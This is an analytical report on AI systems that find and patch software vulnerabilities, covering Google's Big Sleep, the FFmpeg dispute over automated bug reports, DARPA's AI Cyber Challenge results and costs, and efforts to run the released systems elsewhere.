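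By 2026 Google was also training models for the task. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) compares three models on V8, each given the same number of runs. The specially trained model found 55 distinct confirmed flaws, the ordinary version of the same model found 47, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 36. The training raised the count by about a sixth, which is useful but much less than Naptime's harness had added to models two years earlier. The training drew on more than ten years of OSS-Fuzz results and a database of over 700,000 open-source vulnerabilities, both of which Google runs.

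The comparison is less informative about Google's rivals, because Google was testing its own model and Opus 4.6 was no longer Anthropic's best. In a related test on changes to Chrome's code, Popa and Flynn left out newer competing models because their safety guardrails made them refuse the tasks. Google can switch off the guardrails on its own models.

Google has published less about cost than about the other conditions. Popa and Flynn argue that a small, cheap model suits this work because a search has to cover so many paths through the code, and that running such a model several times can be better than calling an expensive one once. In their set-up, CodeMender calls the model up to five times for each final report on CyberGym, the set of tasks drawn from real vulnerabilities. They give no price per confirmed flaw, so a smaller organisation can't work out what a comparable search would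 cost.

### The FFmpeg dispute

FFmpeg is a free media library, maintained largely by volunteers, that browsers, apps and operating systems use to handle video and sound. Big Sleep's first batch covered FFmpeg among other projects, and more reports followed in August and September 2025. According to PiunikaWeb (2025), most of the reports described flaws of low or medium severity, and none included a patch.

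The report that came to symbolize the quarrel described a flaw Big Sleep had found in the code for a LucasArts video format. The flaw affected the first 10 to 20 frames of *Rebel Assault II*, a game from 1995. According to It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*, FFmpeg's maintainers called the finding "CVE slop" and asked whether trillion-dollar companies should use AI to find flaws in volunteers' code without supplying fixes.

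The flaw can be dangerous even though the game is old. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, credits Big Sleep with finding a flaw in FFmpeg's decoder for SANM, a LucasArts format, which may well be the same one. A hostile file can make FFmpeg write four bytes into memory it has already released, even when FFmpeg is only checking whether the file is in that format. The victim doesn't need to own the game. The maintainers' objection was mainly about who should fix the flaw, and it holds even if every report is correct.

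A change in Google's disclosure policy had added to the pressure. Project Zero already gave software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details. In July 2025 Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero and Big Sleep would also publish a notice about a week after each report. The notice gives the product, the report date and the deadline, but no technical details. Willis wanted to help companies that build other people's code into their products, because they often take a long time to pass on a fix. Such notices are useful for FFmpeg because so much other software contains it. But the policy gives volunteers the same public deadline as a chip manufacturer with paid staff.

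Google's security team defended the policy, saying it speeds up fixes and strengthens accountability, according to TechSpot's *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting*. Dan Lorenc of the security company Chainguard sided with Google, arguing that publishing information about vulnerabilities is a public good even if it temporarily burdens maintainers. FFmpeg's developers replied that automated reports arrive with the same urgency as critical flaws and take up time in administrative triage.

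Both sides have a point, because reporting a real flaw makes users safer, but only once someone fixes it. Google was better placed than most to help fix flaws. CodeMender was already sending patches to open-source projects in the months when Big Sleep's reports reached FFmpeg. Google later had its own surge of reports to handle. By March, Chrome had received more bug reports in 2026 than in all of 2025. Staff had spent between 5 and 30 minutes or more checking each report. They automated much of that work, which they estimate saves hundreds of hours a month, and had models draft fixes for most vulnerabilities.

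Google has since offered outside projects money and shared services. In 2026, it and other donors together gave $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega, a project that supports open-source security. The aim, according to Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era*, is to move from discovering flaws to deploying fixes and to give maintainers security tools directly. Google is also a founding member of Akrites, which is meant to provide a central clearinghouse for vulnerability reports and a team to respond to incidents. These measures partly address FFmpeg's complaint, but as Google describes them, neither requires whoever finds a flaw to send a patch with the report.

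## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge: seven autonomous systems in a funded contest

A team in the AI Cyber Challenge found the SQLite flaw that led Google to try Big Sleep on the same program. DARPA held the two-year contest with ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency. The organisers recorded what each competing system spent, which flaws it found and how many of its patches were wrong, whereas Google did not publish Big Sleep's costs or failures.

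Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined those records and the code of all seven finalists. About half of these researchers belonged to the winning team, which calls for some caution, but the rest included the contest's organisers and members of two rival teams.

### How the contest worked

The contest began with 42 teams, and a semifinal in August 2024 cut them to seven. Each finalist had to build a cyber reasoning system, a program that automatically finds, confirms and patches vulnerabilities. The scored round of the final began on June 26, 2025 and ran for about 143 hours, with no human intervention allowed. DARPA announced the results that August. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025) puts this budget at $1,000 or more per challenge, compared with $100 in the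 semifinal.

The organisers planted 63 flaws in open-source projects written in C or Java. They wrote most of these themselves, modelling them on old flaws, so that a language model could not recall the answer from its training data. The smallest project had 16,000 lines of code, and the largest, the network analyser Wireshark, had 4.9 million. In 16 of the 48 scored challenges, a system had to search a whole program. In the other 32, it received a set of code changes and had to find any flaw they introduced, much as Big Sleep did with SQLite.

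Every scored challenge came with fuzz targets, small programs that feed an input to one part of the software, and sanitizers to catch the crash. The systems could therefore check a proof of vulnerability automatically and reliably, but they had no such check for patches. The organisers tested each patch against the proofs from all seven teams, and people then examined it by hand.

The scoring favoured whatever would save a developer the most work. A proof earned between 1 and 2 points and a patch between 3 and 6, depending on how quickly the system submitted it. Systems also received 13 alerts like those from code-checking tools, and could earn up to 1 point for judging whether each was real. A system could gain up to 7 more points by linking the proof, patch and alert for the same flaw, or lose as many by linking them wrongly.

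A multiplier lowered the score on any challenge where a system made many mistakes. The examples that Zhang and colleagues give fit the formula

1 − (1 − *r*)^4

where *r* is the share of submissions that were correct. A system that was right half the time lost about 6% of its points, and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%. This is lenient by the standards of the FFmpeg maintainers, for whom even a correct report can be a burden.

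### Three designs

Shortly before the results came out, Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) reported that the finalists disagreed about whether AI should replace or supplement traditional tools and about how much risk to take with doubtful submissions. The three prize-winning systems differed in these respects.

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won with Atlantis. The system is an ensemble, built on the view that a method is worth including if it finds something the others miss. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes how it handles a challenge. A manager program builds the software in several ways, takes a share of the remaining budget, and starts several fuzzers alongside agents that use language models. The fuzzers and agents pass promising inputs to one another. When an input causes a crash, the manager reruns it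 and compares the crash with earlier ones. If the crash is new, it goes to eight patching agents with different designs, which work until one produces a valid patch.

Each challenge had its own manager and machines, so a failure on one would not stop the rest. A module that combined fuzzing with language models produced 84 of the 118 verified proofs. Almost all the others came from modules specialised in C or Java, which somewhat supports running several methods side by side.

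Trail of Bits, a New York security company, came second with Buttercup. Its engineers divided the work into fixed steps and used models only where traditional tools fell short. Fuzzers searched for bugs, and models wrote extra test inputs for them. Four agents then worked on each patch in order: one diagnosed the cause, one chose a strategy, one wrote the code, and one studied any failure and suggested a fix. The team avoided the most expensive reasoning models because it thought mid-tier ones would suffice if the steps were clear enough. Buttercup read 12.8 billion tokens, about three times as many as Atlantis, but spent less on models.

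Third place went to RoboDuck, from Theori, a company with staff in the United States and South Korea. RoboDuck gave its models the most freedom. It started with a list of suspected flaws from a language model and a code-checking tool, and ranked them partly by how much probability the model assigned to its own answer. One agent then looked for an input that reached the suspect code, and another tried to turn that input into a crash. According to Theori (2025), RoboDuck was the only finalist that could prove a flaw without fuzzing or related techniques, although it also ran fuzzers. It could also submit a patch for a flaw it had been unable to prove.

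| | Atlantis | Buttercup | RoboDuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 43 | 28 | 34 |
| Correct patches | 31 | 19 | 20 |
| Share of submitted patches that were correct | 84% | 79% | 32% |
| Spending on models | $29,400 | $21,100 | $11,500 |
| Spending on computing | $73,900 | $18,500 | $20,300 |
| Final score | 392.8 | 219.4 | 210.7 |

RoboDuck would have finished second without its accuracy penalty. Only 20 of its 63 patches were correct, mostly because of bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges, yet the penalty removed only 7% of its points. A volunteer reviewing those patches would probably have stopped long before the end.

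### What the systems found

On stage in August 2025, the contest's manager announced that the seven systems together had found 54 of 70 planted flaws, or 77%, and patched 43, or 61% (Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*). The organisers later recounted and concluded that they had planted 63. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) uses the corrected total, which raises the shares to 86% found and 68% patched. One sentence there describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that the teams identified, but it is a share of all those planted. The teams patched 80% of the 54 flaws they identified.

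In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. Better models, better engineering and rule changes all contributed to the rise. In the final, budgets were about ten times larger, and a system no longer had to prove a flaw itself to get credit for patching it.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 of these, 12 in Java projects and 6 in C, along with 11 patches. In one case the project's maintainers had already found and fixed the flaw themselves. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 such zero-days in ten projects, 12 of them with patches. Their count is probably better because they had the full competition database and more time.

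The zero-days are stronger evidence than the planted flaws, some of which were crude. A few were backdoors that the organisers had labelled "flag", as in a hacking exercise, and a system could fix them by deleting the code. But 18 or 25 real flaws is a modest number for seven systems searching 54 million lines of code that Google's fuzzers had already been testing for years.

The systems did less well on the alerts, which tested triage directly. Of the 13 alerts, eight were real and five were false. The best team judged ten correctly. Atlantis accepted two of the false alerts because it matched them to crashes that had other causes.

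### "$152 per task"

DARPA reports that teams spent about $152 per competition task, and compares this with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The slide Carney showed on stage defines the figure as the cost per successful submission, which could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on an alert, or a bundle linking them. The $152 is therefore not the cost of finding and fixing a flaw.

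The seven teams spent $359,000 on computing and models, so a cost of $152 per success implies about 2,360 successes. Far fewer scored. The accuracy rates in Zhang and colleagues imply roughly 430 correct submissions, excluding duplicates. Duplicates probably explain most of the difference, because one team, Lacrosse, produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

Neither DARPA nor Zhang and colleagues give a cost per distinct flaw. Dividing the $359,000 by different counts shows how much depends on the choice:

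| What is counted | Number | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Successful submissions, as DARPA counted them | about 2,360 | $152 |
| Correct submissions without duplicates | about 430 | about $830 |
| Distinct flaws found (54 planted, 18 real) | 72 | about $5,000 |
| Distinct flaws patched (43 planted, 11 real) | 54 | about $6,600 |
| Real flaws found | 18 | about $20,000 |

The $5,000 figure is closest to what most people would mean by the cost of finding a flaw, but it covers seven systems that worked on the same code and often found the same flaws. A defender would run only one. RoboDuck spent about $940 for each flaw it found, Buttercup about $1,400 and Atlantis about $2,400. These costs would rise in ordinary use, because the organisers made sure there were flaws to find. Dividing the total bill by the 18 real flaws gives $20,000 each. This overstates the cost, because the systems earned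 most of their points elsewhere, but a defender scanning mature software may pay closer to $20,000 per flaw than $940.

None of these figures includes the cost of building the systems. Trail of Bits received $1 million as one of seven small businesses that DARPA chose to develop an entry (Trail of Bits, 2024). Each finalist then got $2 million to improve its system over the following year, according to Trail of Bits (2025), and the top three won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. If all seven small businesses received the same award, these sums come to $29.5 million, the total Kim and colleagues give for the contest's prizes. That is about 80 times what the teams spent during the final. Others can reuse the software this money paid for, so the full amount should not be counted as the cost of finding 72 flaws. But a defender starting from nothing would face costs of this kind before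 finding any.

### What the systems added to fuzzing

To find out which flaws should have been within reach, Zhang and colleagues ran simpler tools on all 63 under laboratory conditions. For discovery they used plain fuzzing, with 16 processor cores on each fuzz target for up to six hours, and combined the results of three runs. They fuzzed only the targets known to contain flaws, which avoided a lot of fruitless work.

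Plain fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws. It found 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs have to satisfy more rules and many of the flaws make a program hang instead of crash. The organisers had also made many of the C flaws easy to find because they wanted those challenges to test patching.

The contest systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing had missed, 8 in C and 14 in Java. Fifteen of them were in challenges that supplied a set of code changes, which fits the view of Big Sleep's researchers that a model does better with a specific place to start. Two teams had tried directed fuzzing, a traditional technique that steers a fuzzer towards chosen lines of code. Among these flaws, it found none that other teams had missed, so Zhang and colleagues credit the models.

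Models can help find flaws that random fuzzing rarely reaches, such as one in code that runs only after a program decompresses its input. A fuzzer that alters bytes at random will nearly always corrupt the compressed data, and the program will reject the file. A model can read the code, work out what the decompressed data must look like, and write a short script that builds that data and compresses it. The finalists' systems handled web-address encoding, text patterns and PDF files with embedded forms in much the same way. They failed when an input required too many steps, as with a flaw in the download tool curl that required both encryption and a further encoding.

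Seven flaws went undetected by both the fuzzer and every contest system, and no single team found all of the other 22. Six of the systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that the fuzzer missed, so a defender running one of them would benefit less than the combined total suggests.

How much of the gain came from elaborate engineering is less clear, because Zhang and colleagues did not remove parts of each system to measure what they contributed, which would have been very expensive. But Buttercup, RoboDuck and the fourth-placed system, FuzzingBrain, consisted mostly of basic fuzzing plus language models, and all three found several flaws that plain fuzzing missed. Much of the benefit apparently did not require the more specialised techniques that Atlantis added. Team Atlanta, however, concluded from its own work that AI alone was not enough and that traditional tools needed extensive adaptation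 to cope with real software.

### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

Zhang and colleagues tested two basic agents on patching: Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, and MultiRetrieval, a minimal agent from Atlantis that searches the code, writes a patch and tries again if it fails. For every flaw, both received a working proof and a crash report, which contest systems had to produce themselves. Both had up to nine attempts.

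Claude Code wrote patches that passed every automatic check for 53 of the 63 flaws, and MultiRetrieval did so for 57. Two experts then read those patches and rejected 20 of Claude Code's (38%) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's (46%), which left 33 correct patches from Claude Code and 31 from MultiRetrieval.

The rejected patches stopped the crash without properly repairing the program. Some limited repetitions instead of fixing an endless loop. One, for software that unpacks archives, was supposed to block links that pointed outside the archive, but it also rewrote harmless links. Another made an image library produce the wrong colours along the edges of pictures. A maintainer who relied on the project's own tests would have accepted all of these.

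In this experiment, model use cost about $120 for Claude Code and about $222 for MultiRetrieval, and checking each agent's patches took an expert a week. A defender without security researchers would probably find the expert's time harder to supply than the money.

The better contest systems made fewer such mistakes. About 16% of Atlantis's submitted patches were wrong, as were 21% of Buttercup's. The more accurate systems tended to test a patch against several proofs of the same flaw, fuzz the patched program for a few minutes, or have a model review failed attempts. A fifth team, Shellphish, fuzzed for five minutes after each patch and got all of its patches right, but submitted only 11. Some of the gain in accuracy therefore came from holding back doubtful patches, which lowers the error rate without fixing more flaws.

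Between them, the contest systems correctly patched 16 flaws that neither basic agent could patch, but they failed on nine that at least one basic agent could. Time limits caused some of these failures. Atlantis allowed 30 minutes to patch each flaw so that it could handle dozens of challenges at once, and building Wireshark took most of that time.

Team Atlanta's members have published further evidence that tuning helps. *Prism* (2026) describes one of Atlantis's patching agents, which fixed 77 of 92 flaws from the contest, between 27 and 70 percentage points more than the agents it was compared with. *PatchIsland* covers the whole patching ensemble, which fixed 84 of 92 flaws (91%) in the team's own tests and 31 of 43 (72%) in the final. Both papers report the team's tests of its own systems, and the lower rate in the final suggests how much a defender should discount such results.

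### Crashes and unspent credits

Atlantis scored nearly 80% more than Buttercup, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the score differences to which systems kept running. Buttercup stopped scoring after the third of the final's seven phases, and RoboDuck after the fourth. The most likely cause is a version of Wireshark in the third phase, which had 47 fuzz targets of about 21 gigabytes each. Together they needed around a terabyte of disk space, enough to bring down a system that did not manage its disks carefully. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. The sixth-placed team, 42-b3yond-6ug, found almost as many flaws as Atlantis but lost most of the points for them because of a fault in how it submitted patches. Even Atlantis failed silently on every challenge based on one Java project.

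Smaller mismatches also lost the systems points. One flaw in systemd, a component of most Linux systems, caused a crash only on the second run. The organisers ran each proof 100 times, but some systems ran it once and discarded it when it didn't crash. Another flaw showed up only with a particular sanitizer, and Buttercup was the only system to handle it correctly.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably did only plain fuzzing and basic patching would have finished in the top three. The estimate is somewhat hypothetical, since most teams failed to achieve that reliability. Still, it suggests that a defender could get much of the benefit from simple methods if someone kept them running.

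Model credits were evidently not what held most teams back, since five of the seven used less than a quarter of theirs. Team Atlanta used 59% and Trail of Bits 42%, while the bottom three used 6% or less. Teams that spent more on models generally scored higher, but this does not show that spending more would have helped the others, because a system that crashes stops both spending and scoring. Shellphish had set its model budget incorrectly, and 42-b3yond-6ug relied on traditional methods to find flaws, using models in that work only for minor jobs such as writing test inputs.

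### How close the finalists came to evaluation conditions

The leading finalists had large token budgets by the standards of professional testers. Atlantis used about 90 million tokens per challenge and Buttercup about 250 million, averaged over the final's 53 challenges, including five unscored ones. AISI allows 50 million for each attempt at its harder capture-the-flag tasks. The comparison is loose, because a contest challenge could contain several flaws in millions of lines of code, but the systems clearly had enough tokens.

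The teams also had help that an ordinary customer would not get. Anthropic's standard per-minute token limits were too low for so many challenges at once, so the organisers negotiated limits more than four times as high. For development, each team received $100,000 in cloud computing and $150,000 in model credits from the companies supporting the contest, according to Kim and colleagues. The teams could also test their systems under realistic conditions in three unscored practice rounds.

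The teams used commercial models from mid-2025 or earlier, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, so they did not depend on early access to anything stronger. Zhang and colleagues do not list refusals among the causes of failure, but the contest took place before OpenAI and Anthropic placed tighter restrictions on their 2026 models.

The money made the most difference by paying for expert tuning. Theori's *Building Effective LLM Agents* (2025) describes this work as breaking tasks into parts, choosing a small set of suitable tools, giving complicated answers a fixed structure, and adapting to how each model behaves. The teams did this for up to two years. But FuzzingBrain, one of the smallest teams, came fourth with a system in which AI had written more than 90% of the code. The system consisted largely of 23 separate strategies, each a simple script. Only 23% of its patches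 were correct, the lowest share of any team, so AI-written code may have saved the team more effort in building the system than in making it trustworthy.

The contest was stricter than a defender's normal working conditions in that the teams, like OpenAI's experts in the Astra test, could not step in to help. In ordinary use, an engineer who noticed a full disk could have cleared it and restarted the system, and Buttercup and RoboDuck might then have kept scoring. The results therefore probably understate what these companies could do with the same software and models when their own staff could intervene.

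Some finalists also had skills in common with the testers. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*, Trail of Bits had done research for AISI, which found that models were good at writing patches but much less skilled at writing exploits. A company with this experience is unlikely to lack the skill to draw out a model's abilities as fully as an evaluation would. With the models of 2025, the best-funded teams worked under conditions similar in most respects to those of an evaluation, and their main difficulty was keeping a complicated system running on unfamiliar software.

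Stronger models may remove some of that difficulty. Zhang and colleagues expect that the advances of early 2026 will let builders simplify their designs, but that fuzzers and other traditional tools will still help catch models' errors. They see a different obstacle for individual developers and small teams, who need a system that runs cheaply on a single machine. The finalists designed their systems for large cloud clusters, with hundreds of dollars to spend on each challenge.

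## After the contest: running the released systems elsewhere

DARPA required the finalists to publish their systems before collecting their prize money. By September 2025, all seven were free to download, along with the contest's challenges and documentation. In the agency's podcast episode *AIxCC* (2025), a DARPA office director said that people could start patching their software with the systems that day. Carney told developers and maintainers that there was "no excuse not to use this flavor of automation".

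The released code contains much of the expert tuning that the prize money paid for, including the prompts, the division of work among agents and the checks on the agents' answers. If outsiders can run the code with similar results, a typical defender could use that tuning without employing the people who did it.

### Three barriers

*OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reported in March 2026 that the systems were still largely unusable outside their original teams, more than half a year after release. Several of the researchers had helped build Atlantis, so their criticism covered their own work, but they were also presenting a replacement. They studied the code of all seven systems and described three barriers.

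The first is duplicated infrastructure. Every team wrote its own software for coordinating programs across machines, tracking what the models cost, and rebuilding a project to test a patch. This wasted time during the contest and now makes the systems hard to maintain, because each needs its own repairs whenever an AI company or cloud provider changes its interface. Few teams are making those repairs. In slides also titled *OSS-CRS*, Chin (2026) calls the systems "largely unmaintained" and marks two as archived, three as inactive and two as active.

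The second barrier is that the systems depend on a cloud set-up that no longer exists. The contest gave each team machines on Microsoft's Azure service, and the organisers shut that environment down after the final. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 TiB of storage (about 46 terabytes), and it used Azure to add or remove machines during a run. Anyone who wanted to use Atlantis on a new project first had to recreate this set-up.

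Third, the parts of each system are hard to separate. If Atlantis has the better fuzzer and Buttercup the better patcher, a user who wants both has to rewrite one of them to work inside the other system. This also makes it hard for researchers to test which techniques were worth their cost.

The comparison by Chin and colleagues shows that the barriers were higher for some systems than for others. A container image packages a program with everything it needs to run, so the number of images roughly indicates how many pieces a user has to keep working.

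| System | Team | Separately built container images | Way to run it on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | Team Atlanta | 9 or more | None |
| Buttercup | Trail of Bits | 14 or more | Standalone version |
| RoboDuck | Theori | 1 | Standalone version |
| FuzzingBrain | FuzzingBrain | 4 | Standalone version |
| Artiphishell | Shellphish | 53 | Instructions only |
| BugBuster | 42-b3yond-6ug | 16 | None |
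| Lacrosse | Lacrosse | 3 or more | None |

Four of the seven teams had therefore done something to help people without a cloud cluster. Trail of Bits had offered a laptop version of Buttercup since August 2025 and described it as ready for production use. The claim that all seven systems were largely unusable was too strong, and Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed "all seven" to "the majority" in the version of the study they presented in August 2026.

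### Packaging the systems for one machine

OSS-CRS, the replacement, is a common platform for running cyber reasoning systems, alone or together, and does not look for flaws itself. It accepts any project in the format used by OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service. More than 1,000 open-source projects have already prepared build instructions and fuzz targets for OSS-Fuzz.

The user writes one configuration file and runs three commands. The first prepares the chosen systems, the second compiles the project, and the third starts the search. Each system gets its own processor cores and a memory limit. The systems exchange findings through a shared folder, so one can crash without stopping the others. When a system proposes a patch, the platform applies it, rebuilds the project, reruns the proof of vulnerability and then runs the project's own tests. The user gets a set of proofs and patches.

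A gateway that handles every request to a language model enforces the spending caps. It gives each system its own key with a dollar limit, adds up the cost of that system's requests, and rejects any that would exceed the limit. Without such controls, according to Chin and colleagues, a single run can cost more than $1,000 an hour.

The same gateway lets a user replace the models named in the settings for the main part of Atlantis, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were already old by 2026. It can send requests meant for them to newer models, but the team wrote the prompts for the old ones, so some of the released tuning probably loses value as models change.

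Moving three of Atlantis's bug-finding parts to the platform took a little over eight working days. The team did not change the core methods, and it dropped one component that had contributed only 1.7% of Atlantis's results in the contest. This small amount of work suggests that the obstacle was the surrounding software, which fits Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that integration held the systems back more than technique did. But the team knew Atlantis well, and someone new to the code would have needed longer.

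Somebody still has to operate the platform. According to Chin, the operator decides which systems to run, on which project and fuzz target, for how long, with which models, and with how much computing power and money for each. In the slides, this list is meant for security engineers, whom a typical defender doesn't have. A project outside OSS-Fuzz also needs someone to write its fuzz targets before the platform can work on it.

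### Ten bugs in eight projects

Chin and colleagues tested the platform on real software by running the adapted Atlantis on eight OSS-Fuzz projects. The projects ranged from 3,000 to nearly two million lines of code. Some had only recently joined OSS-Fuzz, while others had been fuzzed for years.

Everything ran on a single machine with 32 processor cores and 128 GB of memory, half of which went to Atlantis. That is a strong workstation or a rented server, although Georgia Tech (2026) says the new version can also run on laptops with smaller budgets. Each project got up to 24 hours and $50 of model use. In the DARPA final, Atlantis had spent about $550 on models per challenge, more than ten times as much.

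It found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity. When the study came out, maintainers had fixed three of the ten, confirmed a fourth, and not yet replied to the other six reports.

If each project had one run, the models cost at most $400, or $40 per bug. Renting the machine would have added perhaps a few hundred dollars. The total is still far below the contest's roughly $5,000 per flaw, but it excludes the researchers' time, including the time they spent checking every patch by hand before sending it. They had also prepared a plain fuzzer for the platform as a baseline but reported no results from it on these projects. Plain fuzzing had found more than half of the contest's planted flaws, so it might have found some of these ten bugs.

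The August version of the study gives lower figures, with seven new bugs in six projects, one of them high-severity. Maintainers' replies may explain the drop, since most of the original reports were still unanswered in March. By August the team had also moved components from every other finalist onto the platform. This is good evidence that one group can use another's code, at least when the receiving group has built such a system itself.

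### Who has run the systems since

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry-backed body within the Linux Foundation, took in OSS-CRS in April 2026. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) credits the platform with finding 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, including the web language PHP and U-Boot, which starts up many embedded devices. Team Atlanta ran the platform in these cases. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* reports that maintainers had fixed nine of the 25 and were working on eight more.

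Other finalists have had similar success with their own systems. 42-b3yond-6ug found 12 flaws in the Linux kernel and related components, and ten more in other software. The FuzzingBrain team reports finding 62 flaws in 26 projects between October 2025 and February 2026, of which maintainers confirmed 43 and fixed 36. The team chose the projects, had a language model write new fuzz targets, and then fuzzed each project for 20 hours or more. This removes the need for ready-made fuzz targets, but a badly written target can misuse a library and cause a crash that no real program would. The team therefore runs four checks on every crash, such as whether the fuzz target called the library correctly, and reports a false positive rate under 5%. The count of 62 is still somewhat high, because two of the six flaws listed for the printing software CUPS were, judging by their names, in the fuzzing code.

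DARPA and ARPA-H offered a further $1.4 million in prizes, up to $200,000 for each of the seven finalists, to get the teams to integrate the technology into software that critical infrastructure relies on. The teams proposed open-source packages to examine, and DARPA reviewed the proposals and monitored how the teams dealt with the maintainers. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux, SQLite and Redis, by the time the programme ended in March 2026.

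DARPA paid out $830,000 and left $570,000 unspent. The payments come to exactly $10,000 per vulnerability, although Cybersecurity Dive describes $10,000 as the most a team could earn for one project. Because the payments were rewards, they are poor evidence of what the searches cost. They were large rewards, though, for people who already had working systems.

The 83 flaws are a better result than the 18 real ones DARPA announced from the final, and they are in software that hospitals and utilities use. They are much weaker evidence about whether the systems can be handed over to others, because the teams ran the systems themselves and had to change them first. Outside the contest, the systems had to handle less orderly inputs, find flaws that nobody had planted, and produce reports for people instead of data for a scoring program.

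Even the real flaws from the final needed more human work after the contest. OpenSSF brought in the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which had a specialist firm, Ada Logics, check 27 candidates before anyone reported them. Ada Logics reproduced all 27, but Woeste explains that some still did not count as security problems. For instance, the documentation for Apache POI, a document library, says that users should expect any kind of exception when it opens a file, so an input that only causes an exception is expected behavior. Some projects had already fixed their flaws, probably because the teams had given them the contest's fuzz targets before the checking was finished. Woeste suggests that a cyber reasoning system could itself use a project's documentation to filter out findings that are expected behavior, but the contest had given the teams little reason to build that.

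Patches need the same attention. Diecks reports that the OSS-CRS team reviewed 630 AI-written patches by hand and found that 20% to 40% were wrong even though they had passed every automatic check. Selecting the patch most likely to be correct from several systems' proposals did at least as well as using the best single system. OpenSSF also plans to have people check reports and patches before maintainers see them, which may help volunteer maintainers more than the software does.

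### Infrastructure operators

DARPA also tried to introduce the teams to the companies that run critical infrastructure and to their suppliers. It briefed several sector coordinating councils, the bodies through which American industries discuss security with the government, and Carney spoke to the healthcare council.

Few operators have signed up. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at Theori, told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had agreements with "fewer than five" critical infrastructure organisations. That number is credible because Theori sells this service and would gain from announcing a larger one. The figure covers only Theori, but Nighswander also described slow uptake across sectors.

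Some operators did not understand how such a system would work in their environment. Others thought their own security staff were enough. A third group was interested but couldn't get the necessary permissions, which Nighswander called the biggest limitation so far. None of these reasons concerns token prices or model strength, and cheaper and better models would do little for an organisation whose lawyers or managers have not agreed to let an outside system read its code.

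According to Carney, operators were interested in the systems' ability to test patches. Many run heavily customised equipment and struggle to find out whether a fix will break it. The contest systems had to check their own patches, so they already had some of the tools needed to do this. But they checked patches to open-source programs that they could rebuild at will, which is much easier than checking a change to a pump controller that has to keep running.

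Operators who turn the teams away may still benefit, because equipment makers build many open-source packages into their products. A flaw that Team Atlanta finds in U-Boot, an open-source bootloader, could also be present in these operators' devices, though they benefit only once the fix reaches those devices.

### Medical devices

According to Cybersecurity Dive, the most successful of these partnerships is between Trail of Bits and the US Department of Health and Human Services on medical devices. Michael Brown of Trail of Bits said it had fixed many vulnerabilities with the help of healthcare providers and their suppliers, but he gave no number.

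Trail of Bits built an entirely new system for this instead of using Buttercup. Buttercup works on source code, the text that programmers write, but outside analysts usually receive a medical device's software as binary code, the form that the processor executes. Converting source code to binary code normally removes the comments and most of the names that explain what each part is for, which makes the software much harder for language models to interpret. The company's engineers could apply what they had learned in the contest, but they could reuse little of Buttercup itself.

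ARPA-H, part of the same department, runs a programme called UPGRADE to help hospitals repair vulnerable equipment in days instead of months. ARPA-H's *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats* puts the initial commitment at up to $43 million for ten teams, including teams led by Trail of Bits, Georgia Tech and the manufacturer Siemens Healthineers. Trail of Bits is to build a system that creates and tests several remedies for each flaw, presumably because a hospital cannot always use the obvious one. The aim is to supplement hospitals' limited IT staff.

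In a separate project, described in ARPA-H's *Patchestry*, Trail of Bits is making a tool that would let developers patch a device's software even if the manufacturer no longer exists. It is meant for people who know the programming language C but have no experience with binary code. Although its users must still be able to program, the tool comes closer to giving them the expertise they lack than the release of the contest systems did, because it is being designed around what they can't do.

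### Are the contest tools cheaper?

Members of the teams say their tools cost far less than searching code with a leading model. Trent Brunson, director of research and development at Trail of Bits, compared using Claude for this to eating at an expensive restaurant with no prices on the menu. He told Cybersecurity Dive that a company might spend $50,000 or $75,000 on tokens without realising it and get only trivial bugs.

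The OSS-CRS trial supports part of this. At $50 per project, even a small company could afford the models. But the saving came mainly from the cap, and customers can also set a spending limit on most ways of using Claude. Without a cap, the contest systems can be just as expensive. At the $1,000 an hour that Chin and colleagues warn of, a run would reach Brunson's $50,000 in a little over two days. Atlantis averaged about $720 an hour for models and machines together while working on dozens of challenges in the final, so $1,000 an hour is probably near the worst case.

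The comparison is also less clear-cut than it sounds because the contest tools buy their tokens from the same companies. Atlantis uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It saves money by having fuzzers do part of the searching without using tokens, and by giving the models narrow jobs that cheaper models can handle. Those savings apply to code with fuzz targets and to flaws that cause crashes. Patching with general-purpose agents can also be very cheap. Claude Code's bill for the contest's planted flaws was $120.

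A defender needs to know the cost per confirmed flaw on the same code, including the time people spend checking. Brunson gave no such figure for either approach. A $50 search that finds two bugs and a $50,000 search that finds a hundred could both be good value, depending on the bugs.

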